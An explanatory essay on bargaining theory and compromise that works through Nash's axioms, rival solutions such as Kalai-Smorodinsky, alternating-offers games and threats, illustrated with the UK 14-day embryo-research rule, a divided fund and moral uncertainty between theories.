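# Bargaining and Compromise Among Moral Theories and Stakeholders

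## What a bargaining problem consists of

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory that studies situations in which two or more parties could all gain from an agreement, but more than one agreement is possible and the parties rank them differently. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the subject its mathematical form, and its examples include trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union. Philosophers and computer scientists later applied the same mathematics to other cases, such as a person torn between moral theories or an AI system that has to serve several people.

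In the debate over British law on human embryo research, the parties disagreed about values. The first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, and a dispute followed over the embryos that the procedure leaves unused. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes two camps. One held that human life deserves protection from fertilisation onwards and wanted a ban on research. The other gave embryos little or no moral status, argued that research could help with infertility and miscarriage, and wanted research allowed for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. It considered cut-offs on the fifth and eleventh days but settled on the fourteenth, when the primitive streak, a precursor of the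 brain and spinal cord, appears. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990.

Neither camp got what it had asked for. Three members of the committee refused to endorse the recommendation, and people on both sides called the fourteenth day arbitrary. Yet both camps have lived under the limit for more than thirty years. It was still in force when the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced, in *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026), that over 100 members of the public would meet to deliberate on it. The research camp's concession has grown over that time. In the 1980s nobody could keep an embryo alive for two weeks, so the camp gave up nothing it could yet have used. In 2016 two groups of scientists kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and calls for an extension followed. According to the Nuffield Council, the UK's fertility regulator has since called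 for one too.

### Parties, utilities and the feasible set

A *party* is any participant in a bargain, whether a person, a group, or a moral theory treated as if it were a person. A *stakeholder* is anyone the decision affects, party or not. For example, a woman who has had several miscarriages has a stake in embryo research even if nobody consults her about it.

The theory represents what a party wants with a *utility*, a number for how good that party considers an outcome. The numbers come from choices between gambles. For the research camp, its favourite outcome, no limit, has utility 1 and a ban has utility 0. If the camp would find a 14-day limit for certain exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of no limit and a 30 per cent chance of a ban, the 14-day limit has utility 0.7. For the other camp, a ban has utility 1 and no limit has utility 0. If that camp also gives the 14-day limit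 0.7, the pairs of utilities, with the research camp's listed first, are (1, 0) for no limit, (0.7, 0.7) for the 14-day limit and (0, 1) for a ban. These figures are made up for illustration. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses the same three pairs for a choice on which two moral theories disagree.

Preferences among gambles alone determine a party's utilities, so the zero and unit of each party's scale are arbitrary. If *u* describes a party correctly, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Multiplying all the research camp's utilities by ten changes nothing about the camp, but the 14-day limit then has a utility of 7 for the camp and 0.7 for its opponents. The claim that the limit is worth as much to one side as to the other therefore has no meaning without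 a common unit from outside the two scales. Money can serve as that unit where each party values every extra pound about equally, and Nash shows that under his rule both bargainers then make the same money profit. An ethical judgement about how much each party's gains count could also provide one. In a dispute over the moral status of embryos, neither is available in a form that both camps accept.

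The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach together. Nash illustrates it with Bill and Jack, who barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Bill values the book at 2 and the pen at 10, while Jack values the book at 4 and the pen at 1, so swapping them gains Bill 8 and Jack 3. Trading Bill's whip for Jack's toy adds 2 for Bill and 1 for Jack. Trading Bill's ball and bat for Jack's knife adds the same amounts again, which brings the total gains to 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack and leaves no further trade that would help both.

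The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. Bill and Jack's frontier includes points other than (12, 5). If Bill keeps his ball, the gains are (14, 4), and if he gives up the ball but Jack keeps his knife, they are (6, 7). Swapping only the book for the pen gives (8, 3), which is feasible but lies inside the frontier.

A lottery over agreements also counts as an agreement. Bill and Jack could make all three exchanges but let a coin toss decide who ends up with the knife. Their expected gains are then (9, 6), halfway between (12, 5) and (6, 7). No division of the nine objects gives that pair, because every object is worth an even number to Bill. If a lottery gives agreement A with chance *p* and agreement B with chance 1 − *p*, its utility to each party is *p* times the utility of A plus (1 − *p*) times the utility of B. As *p* goes from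 0 to 1, the pair of expected utilities moves along the straight line between the points for B and A. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is *convex*, so lotteries make the feasible set convex. Nash needs this property because it guarantees that his rule picks a single outcome.

Assuming convexity requires that parties care only about the chances a lottery gives them and do not mind drawing lots as such. This is easy to accept in small matters. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) gives the example of a couple who disagree about going to the park or the movies and may agree to toss a coin or let Sunday's weather decide. People who would toss a coin over an outing may well refuse to toss one over embryo research. On the illustrative numbers, they would also have no need to, because a coin toss between a ban and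 no limit gives (0.5, 0.5), which is worse for both camps than the 14-day limit.

### Disagreement and solutions

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the parties reach no agreement. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any party can cause disagreement alone. So no party has reason to accept less than it would get at the disagreement point. Nash sets each party's utility to zero at that point, which leaves only the units of each utility scale arbitrary, and considers only cases in which both parties could gain from a deal.

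The disagreement point can determine whether a party has reason to accept an offer. If failure to agree had meant embryo research without any legal limit, the research camp would have had a utility of 1 without a deal, and no reason to accept 0.7. If failure had meant that public hostility stopped the research, the same offer would have been attractive.

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and picks one outcome. The best-known, the Nash solution, picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Such a rule can be used to predict where negotiators will end up or to advise them, as an arbitrator would. Kıbrıs separates these uses because records of real negotiations can refute a prediction, whereas advice has to give outcomes that the parties find desirable, even if real negotiators rarely reach them. Nash assumed that bargainers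 are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, which is true of few real negotiators.

This simplicity means that two disputes with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and get the same answer, even if one is about tariffs and the other about embryos. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this feature. Rights, earlier promises and who started the quarrel affect the answer only by changing someone's utilities or fallback.

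### Other ways to settle a conflict

Persuasion resolves a conflict when the parties exchange reasons until they reach a consensus, meaning they all think the outcome is right. *When Is It Hard to Compromise?* (Räikkä, 2025) uses the sale of an old apartment to distinguish consensus from compromise. The buyer and seller may discuss the details and agree on the correct price, in which case neither has to concede anything. If they instead sign at a price that the seller still thinks is too low and the buyer too high, they have compromised.

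Voting does not require voters to converge on a view or the losers to consent to the outcome. An ordinary ballot records which option each voter prefers, but not how strongly. If 51 per cent of voters favour no limit on embryo research and 49 per cent favour a ban, a vote gives the minority its worst outcome. Adding the 14-day limit as a third option does not change the result if everyone still votes for their favourite.

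Adding up welfare does take account of how strong preferences are. This method chooses the option with the highest total utility across the parties, perhaps after weighting each party's utilities. On the numbers above, the 14-day limit wins with a total of 1.4, against 1 for either extreme. But multiplying the research camp's utilities by ten describes the same preferences equally well, and the totals then become 10 for no limit, 7.7 for the 14-day limit and 1 for a ban, so no limit wins. Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore first justify a choice of unit. Even then, the option with the highest total can leave one party with nothing, because no party has a veto.

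Bargaining also uses the strength of each party's preferences. But under a rule such as Nash's, those strengths need not be measured in a common unit, and each party can refuse a deal. Because they can refuse, the problem must include a disagreement point, which brings in any unfairness in the parties' fallbacks. Someone who will starve without a deal will accept poor terms, and nothing in the set-up corrects for that.

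Real disputes mix these methods. The Warnock committee heard arguments and recommended a compromise, and Parliament then decided by majority. Opponents of embryo research therefore never had the veto that a bargain in the strict sense would have given them.

### Compromise

Räikkä counts an agreement as a compromise if both sides voluntarily make concessions and some disagreement remains. By this standard, committee members who preferred another rule but signed on to the fourteen-day limit made a compromise, and the three who refused did not. Cavaliere reports that critics in both camps accused the committee of dodging the question of when an embryo becomes a person. The committee did leave that question open, but a compromise between people who answer it differently can hardly settle it.

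Some philosophers reserve the word "compromise" for matters of great importance and call an agreement on a haggled price a mere deal. Räikkä uses it for both. This wider sense suits bargaining theory, because a party's utilities do not distinguish what it wants for itself from what it thinks is right. Wants and moral beliefs still differ in how they conflict. Someone who wants Korean food for dinner can accept that her friend prefers Italian, but someone who believes that experiments on embryos are wrong must also believe that anyone who disagrees is mistaken and ought to change their mind. Many philosophers infer that conflicts of principle are harder to settle by compromise. Räikkä doubts this, and holds that where they are harder, the reason is contingent.

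A compromise can also be plainly bad. Räikkä imagines two doctors treating a heart patient. One favours treatment A and the other favours B, and the treatments in between are much riskier than either. Both doctors want the patient to live, so each would prefer the other's treatment to an intermediate one. The intermediate treatments therefore lie inside the Pareto frontier. Both doctors would also prefer a coin toss between A and B to an intermediate treatment, and Räikkä thinks it best that one of them give way.

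### The fund example

Suppose two parties must divide a fund, and neither gets any of it unless both sign, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The first party receives a share *x* and values it at *x*, while the second receives the remaining 1 − *x* and values it at √(1 − *x*). Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses these utilities in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and Kıbrıs describes a problem of the same form in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff.

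Because the second party's utility is the square root of its share, its first gains matter most to it. The first quarter of the fund raises its utility from 0 to 0.5, while the last quarter raises it only from 0.87 to 1. It values a guaranteed quarter of the fund as much as a coin toss for the whole, whereas the first party would want a guaranteed half. Economists call the second party risk-averse and the first risk-neutral.

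The graph of this problem has the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Giving the second party everything produces the point (0, 1). Giving the first party a quarter of the fund produces (0.25, 0.87), an equal split (0.5, 0.71), three quarters (0.75, 0.5), and the whole fund (1, 0). The curve through these points is the Pareto frontier. It falls gently at first and then more and more steeply, bulging away from the disagreement point. The points between the curve and the axes are feasible but wasteful. For example, paying 45 per cent to each party and leaving a tenth unspent gives (0.45, 0.67), and both would prefer the equal split. A coin toss for the whole fund gives (0.5, 0.5), which also lies below the curve, so lotteries add nothing to the frontier in this case.

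Requiring both parties to consent rules out few divisions, because both would rather accept any division that gives each of them something than have no deal. An equal split of the money is an obvious candidate, but it gives utilities of 0.5 and 0.71. We can't tell whether the second party's larger number is a reason to give it less money, because the example gives no way to compare the two parties' units of utility.

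### One mind or several people

The two parties to the fund may be separate people or groups, or two moral theories between which one donor is undecided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe such a donor, James, who has a fixed budget for charity and cannot tell whether it would do more good against poverty or for animal welfare, because he does not know how much animal suffering counts. James faces *moral uncertainty*, which means he has to act while unsure which moral theory is right. His *credence* in a theory is his degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. The bargaining approach treats every theory in which James has some credence as a party and uses that credence as its *bargaining weight*, a number representing how much the party counts.

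Much of the bargaining framework applies easily to moral theories. A moral theory that ranks gambles consistently yields utilities whose zero point and unit are arbitrary, as a person's preferences do. Theories that consider only the worst case do not rank gambles this way, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that they do not know how to include them. James's possible donations, including lotteries over them, form a feasible set with a Pareto frontier. Bargaining also has the advantage of not needing a common unit, since moral theories do not come with a rate of exchange between them.

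The negotiation does not carry over to moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of theories bargaining "only metaphorical". Theories don't make offers, bluff or walk out, and there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. When people bargain, one can try to find out what the disagreement point is, but for James a theorist has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider doing nothing and other candidates, and find none uniquely compelling.

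Bargaining among theories also lacks consent, which is one reason to respect an outcome. When two people settle voluntarily, they take on a commitment that, on Räikkä's account, binds them much as a promise does, even if the terms later look poor. A theory cannot make commitments, so if James splits his budget, he needs some other reason to think the split is right, for instance that each theory he takes seriously ranks it fairly high.

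Separate people do make commitments, but they also hide what they want, make threats and break their word. A single utility function can describe a group only if its members have already settled their differences or somebody has decided how to combine their views. Many stakeholders take no part in the bargaining, so someone else has to speak for them or work out what they would have accepted.

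## Rules that select one agreement

Both parties to the fund would accept almost any division of it, so their consent alone cannot determine which one they should agree to. Nash listed *axioms*, or properties that a reasonable rule ought to have, and then worked out which rules have all of them. Anyone who dislikes the result has to say which axiom to give up, as the people who proposed the main rivals to Nash's rule did.

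### Nash's four axioms

- Efficiency. The rule picks a point on the Pareto frontier. Nash reasons that each party wants as much utility as it can get from the final bargain.
- Symmetry. If the problem looks the same after the two parties swap places, both get the same gain. For Nash this expresses equal bargaining skill.
- Independence of utility scale. Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the rule picks.
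- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the rule picks some agreement, and then other options disappear while that agreement and the disagreement point stay as they were. The rule must still pick the same agreement.

Only the last of these needs much defence. Nash argues that if two rational people would settle on a certain bargain, they should also be willing to promise beforehand not to consider some of the others. After promising, they have fewer options but no reason to change their minds. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because people dispute whether the missing options are irrelevant.

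Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the feasible outcome with the largest Nash product,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their utilities without one. For Bill and Jack, the barterers, the rule picks the deal in which Bill gives his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. The gains are 12 and 5, and their product is 60. If Bill keeps his ball, the gains of 14 and 4 give only 56, and the coin toss over the knife, with 9 and 6, gives 54.

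In the fund example, the product is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 2/3. The first party gets 0.667 of the money and the second 0.333, for utilities of 0.667 and 0.577. Starting from an equal split, moving one per cent of the fund to the first party raises its utility by 2 per cent and lowers the second party's by about 1 per cent, so the product rises. At two thirds, the same transfer raises the first party's utility by 1.5 per cent and lowers the second's by the same percentage, so the product stops rising. Percentage changes in utility are the same in any unit, so the rule doesn't need a common unit.

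### Why the axioms force the product

The fund example can illustrate Nash's proof. Dividing the first party's utilities by 0.667 and the second's by 0.577 moves the Nash outcome to (1, 1). By independence of scale, this change of units does not affect the choice.

On the new scales, no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, say (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) with *a* + *b* above zero. Because the feasible set is convex, it would also contain every point on the line from (1, 1) to that one. A point a small fraction *t* of the way along has the product

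(1 + *ta*)(1 + *tb*) = 1 + *t*(*a* + *b*) + *t*²*ab*,

and for small enough *t* this is more than 1. But (1, 1) was the point with the largest product, so there can be no such point.

The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side along the line where the utilities add up to 2. If that square were the feasible set, efficiency would require a point on this side and symmetry would require equal gains, so the rule would have to pick (1, 1). Removing the infeasible parts of the square leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must still pick it. Converting back to the original units gives the division at two thirds.

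The proof also shows that there is always a pair of units in which the Nash outcome gives both parties equal gains and the largest possible total. Equality and total welfare usually conflict, and the two rules that pursue them separately require someone to choose the units first.

### Three other rules

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives and kept the rest. Their rule uses each party's *aspiration*, the most that the party could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. Writing the aspirations as *a*₁ and *a*₂, the rule goes as far out as the feasible set allows while keeping

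(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*a*₂ − *d*₂).

Each party thus gets the same fraction of its best possible gain. For each, that gain is the whole fund, which it values at 1, so the condition becomes *x* = √(1 − *x*). The solution is *x* = 0.618, so each party gets 61.8 per cent of its best possible gain.

The new axiom, *individual monotonicity*, requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's aspiration stays the same. Nash's rule violates this axiom. In a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Adding the point (1, 0.7) enlarges the set so that, whatever the first party gets, the second can have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky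 rule, both parties' payoffs rise from 0.75 to 0.769.

The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, equalizes the gains themselves:

*u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂, with both as large as possible.

On the fund, the egalitarian rule gives the same equation and the same share, 0.618, but only because the two aspirations are equal in the units of the example. The rule satisfies the strongest monotonicity axiom, since no party loses when the feasible set grows. But it is not independent of scale, and on some problems it is not fully efficient. If one party can gain at most 0.5 from any agreement, the rule limits the other to 0.5 as well, even when the other could gain 0.8 without making the first worse off.

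The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum *u*₁ + *u*₂. For the fund, the sum is *x* + √(1 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 0.75, where shifting a little more money adds as much to one party's utility as it takes from the other's. The rule is efficient, symmetric and independent of irrelevant alternatives, but the outcome it selects depends on the units used to measure each party's utility. The rule also does not depend on the disagreement point, and it can select more than one outcome. On Nash's numbers for Bill and Jack, several divisions reach the largest total gain, 18. In one, Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. In another, Bill gains 20 and Jack, left with only the book, is 2 worse off than with no trade. Kıbrıs notes that restricting the rule to outcomes both parties prefer to disagreement would exclude cases like Jack's. The restriction would let Jack veto a loss, but it would not entitle him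 to any particular share of the gains.

### Doubling one party's numbers

Now multiply all the second party's utilities by two, so that it values its share at 2√(1 − *x*) with its preferences unchanged.

| Rule | First party's share | Share after doubling | Independent of utility scale? | Independent of irrelevant alternatives? | Can a party lose when the feasible set grows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
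| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | yes | yes | yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | yes | no | only if the other's aspiration changes |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.75 | 0 | no | yes | yes |

Under Nash's rule every product doubles, so the same division still gives the largest one. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the second party's gain and its aspiration both double, so the fraction is unchanged. The other two rules shift the division in opposite directions. The egalitarian condition becomes *x* = 2√(1 − *x*), which leaves the second party with 17.2 per cent of the money, because even that small share now gives it a utility of 0.828. The sum becomes *x* + 2√(1 − *x*), and the second party receives the entire fund because any pound now adds more utility with it than with the first party.

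If the doubling is only a change of notation, both of these responses are mistakes. But if the second party's gains really do matter twice as much as anyone had thought, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cannot take that into account. Anyone choosing among the four rules therefore has to decide first whether comparisons between the parties mean anything in the case at hand. Someone who thinks they do must still choose between helping the party that gets more out of each pound and helping the party that is worse off.

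### Bargaining weights

Symmetry is the easiest of Nash's axioms to relax. Without it, the other three, together with the requirement that parties do no worse than at the disagreement point, allow a whole class of rules that maximize

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*),

where the bargaining weight *p* lies between 0 and 1. Equal weights bring back the ordinary Nash solution. For the fund the first party's share works out at 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.5 that is 0.667, and with *p* = 0.25 it falls to 0.4. At *p* = 1 the first party takes everything and is in effect a dictator, and nothing in the remaining axioms forbids this.

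Giving two parties weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has the same effect as counting the second party's gain three times in the product, as though that party were three people with identical preferences. Weights are therefore a natural way to represent groups of different sizes, or the credences of the donor who is undecided between two charities. They do not reintroduce the problem of units, because doubling one party's utilities still multiplies every product by the same constant.

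Changing the weights in a sum can have more abrupt effects. If the rule maximizes 0.25*x* + 0.75√(1 − *x*), the first party gets nothing, and it would get nothing at any weight up to one third. Maximizing the product always gives a party with a positive weight some gain, because a gain of zero would make the whole product zero.

### From the sum to the worst-off party

The sum, the product and the egalitarian rule belong to one family. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, credit it to the economist Hervé Moulin and use it to set up a comparison of the sum and the product in surveys. Writing *u* for a party's gain over the disagreement point, the rule maximizes the total, across parties, of

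*u*^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

where α, which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the plain sum. At α = 1 the fraction has no value, but as α approaches 1 the rule approaches maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the gains, and that is the same as maximizing their product. As α grows without limit, the smallest gain comes to outweigh everything else and the rule becomes *maximin*, which makes the worst-off party's gain as large as it can be. (The formula as Moore and colleagues print it leaves out the division by 1 − α. Without it, any α above 1 would favour the worst outcomes instead of the best.)

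For the fund, the first party's share falls from 0.75 at α = 0 to 0.69 at α = 0.5, 0.667 at α = 1, 0.647 at α = 2 and 0.625 at α = 10, and it approaches 0.618 as α increases further. Most of the fall occurs between α = 0 and α = 1, so on this problem the choice between 0 and 1 matters more than the choice between 2 and 10.

The family also explains the odd behaviour in the table. Doubling the second party's utilities multiplies its term by 2^(1 − α), so its gains count for more when α is below 1 and for less when α is above 1. At α = 1, which gives the product, doubling adds log 2 to every option and does not change the choice. The product is therefore the only member of the family that works without a common unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is not a member, but it is equivalent to applying maximin after dividing each party's gain by its best possible gain.

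### Alternating offers

Axioms specify what an agreement should look like but not how the parties would reach it. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed a second approach of modeling the negotiation as a game in which each side acts only for itself and seeing where it ends. The version economists now use most is Ariel Rubinstein's (1982), in which the parties take turns making offers.

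The first party proposes a division of the fund. The second either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses. Each refusal carries a 10 per cent chance that talks collapse and neither party gets anything. If talks continue, the second party makes a proposal, which the first may accept or refuse. The parties keep taking turns proposing, with no final round.

Let *x* be the share that the first party asks for when it is proposing, and *y* the share that the second party leaves it when the roles are reversed. A responder accepts anything at least as good as refusing, and a proposer has no reason to offer more than that. The first party, by refusing *y*, would have a 90 per cent chance of getting *x* in the next round, so

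*y* = 0.9*x*.

The second party is in the same position when it hears *x*. Its utilities are square roots, so

√(1 − *x*) = 0.9√(1 − *y*).

Together the equations give *x* = 0.701 and *y* = 0.631. The first party asks for 70.1 per cent and the second accepts at once. Rubinstein proved that games of this kind have only one outcome if neither side can gain from threats it would not carry out.

Going first gives a party an advantage here, but the advantage shrinks as the risk of collapse falls. If δ is the chance that talks survive a refusal, the first party's opening demand is (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). With δ = 0.99, the first party would demand 0.670, whereas the second party would offer it 0.663 if the second party went first. As δ approaches 1, both figures approach two thirds, the Nash solution.

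This result does not depend on the square root. Multiplying out the two equations shows that the two proposals have the same Nash product, which is 0.383 when the risk is 10 per cent. The product peaks at 0.385, at a division between the two proposals. As the risk falls, the proposals move towards each other, always with that division between them, and eventually converge on it.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the result holds for two reasons to settle: the risk of breakdown, as above, and impatience, where each round of delay makes any agreement worth a little less. If the parties are unequally impatient, they reach the weighted Nash solution, so a party can have more weight merely because it is better able to wait. Suppose each round of delay reduces the first party's utility by 3 per cent and the second's by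 1 per cent. The first party then asks for only 0.404. As the rounds get shorter, with the losses kept in the same 3:1 ratio, its share falls to 0.4, the same as with a bargaining weight of 0.25.

Other games also lead to Nash's solution. Kıbrıs describes one, by Eric van Damme, in which each party names a bargaining rule instead of a sum of money. If the two rules conflict, neither party can get more than its own rule proposed for it, and the parties apply both rules again to the agreements that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's.

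Researchers who build automated negotiators use both routes. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) cites the axioms and the alternating-offers result in taking the Nash solution as the fairness target for a generative model that proposes divisions. By the paper's own measure, the model reached 99 per cent of the ideal on synthetic problems, but 54 and 89 per cent on two collections of human negotiations. The alternating-offers game gives weaker support than the axioms for calling the target fair. It shows what self-interested and fully informed parties would get from each other, and a party that loses only a third as much by waiting gets more for a reason that has little to do with fairness. The game also predicts that the first offer is always accepted, which strikes give reason to doubt.

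### Whether irrelevant alternatives are irrelevant

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that Nash's rule leaves out what each party could have hoped for. Suppose the donor behind the fund adds a condition that the second party may receive at most a third. Nash's rule had already given it exactly a third, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives nothing changes. But the second party now gets the best outcome open to it, while the first party, which could still have had everything, gets two thirds. The first party might object that it alone has to compromise. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which accommodates this objection, the donor's condition raises the first party's share from 0.618 to 0.791.

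Nash's argument about promising in advance is a weak answer, because a party whose claim rests on the excluded options would be foolish to make the promise. The alternating-offers game provides a better one. As the risk of breakdown becomes small, the parties only propose divisions close to the Nash solution, and nobody refuses an offer in the hope of getting the whole fund. The donor's condition rules out demands that the second party would not have made, or would barely have made, and the limit of the game is two thirds with or without it. The axiom therefore looks right as a prediction about that kind of negotiation. But an arbitrator who has to justify a division to both parties may well think that the hopes a party lost when options were excluded should count.

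But counting aspirations also has a drawback, because a party can then gain from options that no one intends to use. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, lifting the donor's condition would raise the second party's share from 20.9 back to 38.2 per cent of the money, because that party could then hope for the whole fund, even though it would receive nowhere near that much.

A worse problem is that the rule can pick inefficient outcomes when there are three or more parties. Roth proved this in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, and also proved that no efficient rule has all the other properties that single out this rule for two parties. For example, two parties might divide one unit of utility between them, while a third gets 1 from any agreement they reach. All three have an aspiration of 1, so the rule requires equal gains. The first two can then get at most 0.5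 each, so the third must give up half of what it could have had, which benefits no one.

*Fair Bargains*, a paper on bargaining and distributive justice, raises a further difficulty. It applies a test under which arbitrators who are willing to compare the parties' levels of utility should reject an agreement if swapping the parties' gains in another available agreement would leave one party better off and neither worse off. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules pass this test, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, surprisingly, fails it. For instance, if the frontier runs in straight lines through (0, 12.5), (10, 12.4), (12, 10) and (15, 0), the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks (12, 10), which gives both parties 80 per cent of their best possible gain. But (10, 12.4) is also available, and swapping its gains gives (12.4, 10), which is better for the first party and no worse for the second. Nash's rule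 always passes the test, because swapping the gains does not change their product.

This does not show that excluded options never matter, but it does suggest that aspirations are an awkward way to account for them. On balance, Nash's axiom has held up better than its critics expected.

### Need and fear of risk

The objection to independence of scale is more serious for anyone who wants to use Nash's rule as advice. If both parties valued money in proportion to its amount, they would split the fund equally. Because the second party is risk-averse, it receives only a third under Nash's rule and 38.2 per cent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Kıbrıs reports a general result by Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler that, under either rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. People who avoid gambles with money often have so little that the first few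 hundred pounds decide whether they can pay the rent. A rule that gives them less because they are risk-averse seems to do the opposite of what it should.

The objection has no force if Nash's rule is meant to predict agreements, because in the game of alternating offers a party that fears the collapse of talks does accept worse terms. If the rule is meant as a recommendation, it needs a defence, and the usual one is that utilities built from choices among gambles do not measure need. The curve √(1 − *x*) fits a tenant behind on the rent and a rich man who dislikes gambling equally well. An arbitrator who knows which of them is bargaining can use a bargaining weight to add that information, which the bargaining problem leaves out. Lowering the first party's weight to one third, for example, makes Nash's rule split the money equally. But this concedes much of the objection, since the ethical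 judgement now lies in the choice of weight, and the axioms offer no guidance about that.

Switching to a rule that depends on scale may not solve the problem either. In the original units, the sum rule gives the second party a quarter of the fund, less than it gets under the Nash solution. As the doubling showed, whether a different unit would help or harm that party depends on the rule.

Parties that report their own utilities may also gain by misreporting them. Under the utilitarian sum, the second party could raise its share of the fund from a quarter to all of it by doubling the utilities it reports. Under the egalitarian rule, it would gain by understating them. Scaling utilities up or down doesn't change the outcome under Nash's rule, and this may be the best practical argument for independence of scale where people report their own preferences. A party can still gain by hiding its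 aversion to risk. If the second party passes for risk-neutral, its share under Nash's rule rises from a third to a half. Kıbrıs cites a proof by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian that every party does best to claim the least risk-averse preferences it can, whatever the other does. When there is a single good to divide and both parties do this, they split it equally.

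## Fallback positions, threats and coalitions

In the fund example, neither party got anything without a deal. Suppose instead that the donor would pay the first party 30 per cent of the fund even if talks failed, and the second party nothing. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0), and the Nash product becomes

(*x* − 0.3) × √(1 − *x*),

which is largest at *x* = 0.767 instead of 0.667. If the first party can secure a share *d* alone, its Nash share is (2 + *d*)/3, so the agreement passes on a third of any improvement in its fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises its share from 0.618 to 0.733, and the egalitarian rule raises it from 0.618 to 0.775. The utilitarian sum stays at 0.75 because it takes no account of the disagreement point.

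The same guarantee would help the second party far more. If the donor promised it 30 per cent and the first party nothing, the second party's share under Nash's rule would rise from 33.3 to 62.1 per cent, because it would have much less to fear from a breakdown once its first gains were safe.

A party can also gain by lowering the other's fallback. Suppose that without a deal the first party would get 30 per cent of the fund and the second 4 per cent, which the second values at 0.2. Nash's rule then gives the second party 30.7 per cent. Now suppose the second party could bring a lawsuit that would use up both guarantees. If it commits itself to suing unless there is a deal, the disagreement point returns to (0, 0) and its share rises to 33.3 per cent, even though actually suing would hurt it.

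### Choosing threats before bargaining

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash made the choice of threats part of the bargaining. Each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. The parties learn each other's threats, and then each names the utility it demands. Both get what they demanded if the two demands are feasible together; otherwise, both must carry out their threats.

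Many pairs of demands are stable at the last step, because neither party wants to change its demand if the other keeps its own. Nash narrowed these pairs down to the Nash solution by making the parties slightly unsure where the Pareto frontier lies. Its disagreement point is the outcome of the two threats, so each party can work out in advance which agreement any pair of threats would produce. Along the frontier one party's gain is the other's loss, so the parties have no common interest when they choose threats. Nash proved that this contest has a definite solution.

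The commitment matters because a party free to reconsider after talks failed would often prefer not to carry out its threat, and an opponent who knew this would ignore it.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied game theory to a quarrel between neighbours in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the jazz trumpet in adjoining rooms with thin walls, and both can play only during the same hour each evening. The utilities below fit the story, with Luke's listed first.

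| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Luke is silent | 4, 10 | 2, 1 |

Each man most wants to play alone. Of the two bad outcomes, silence and both instruments at once, Luke prefers the silence and Matthew prefers the noise.

In Nash's model both threaten to play every evening. If either threatened only to keep quiet, the other could play alone every evening without a deal. The disagreement point is therefore both playing at once, and the two bargain over the fraction *q* of evenings that go to Luke. The product of their gains is (3 + 3*q*)(8 − 7*q*), which is largest at *q* = 1/14, so Luke gets one evening in fourteen. If the disagreement point were silence instead, he would get 31 per cent of the evenings.

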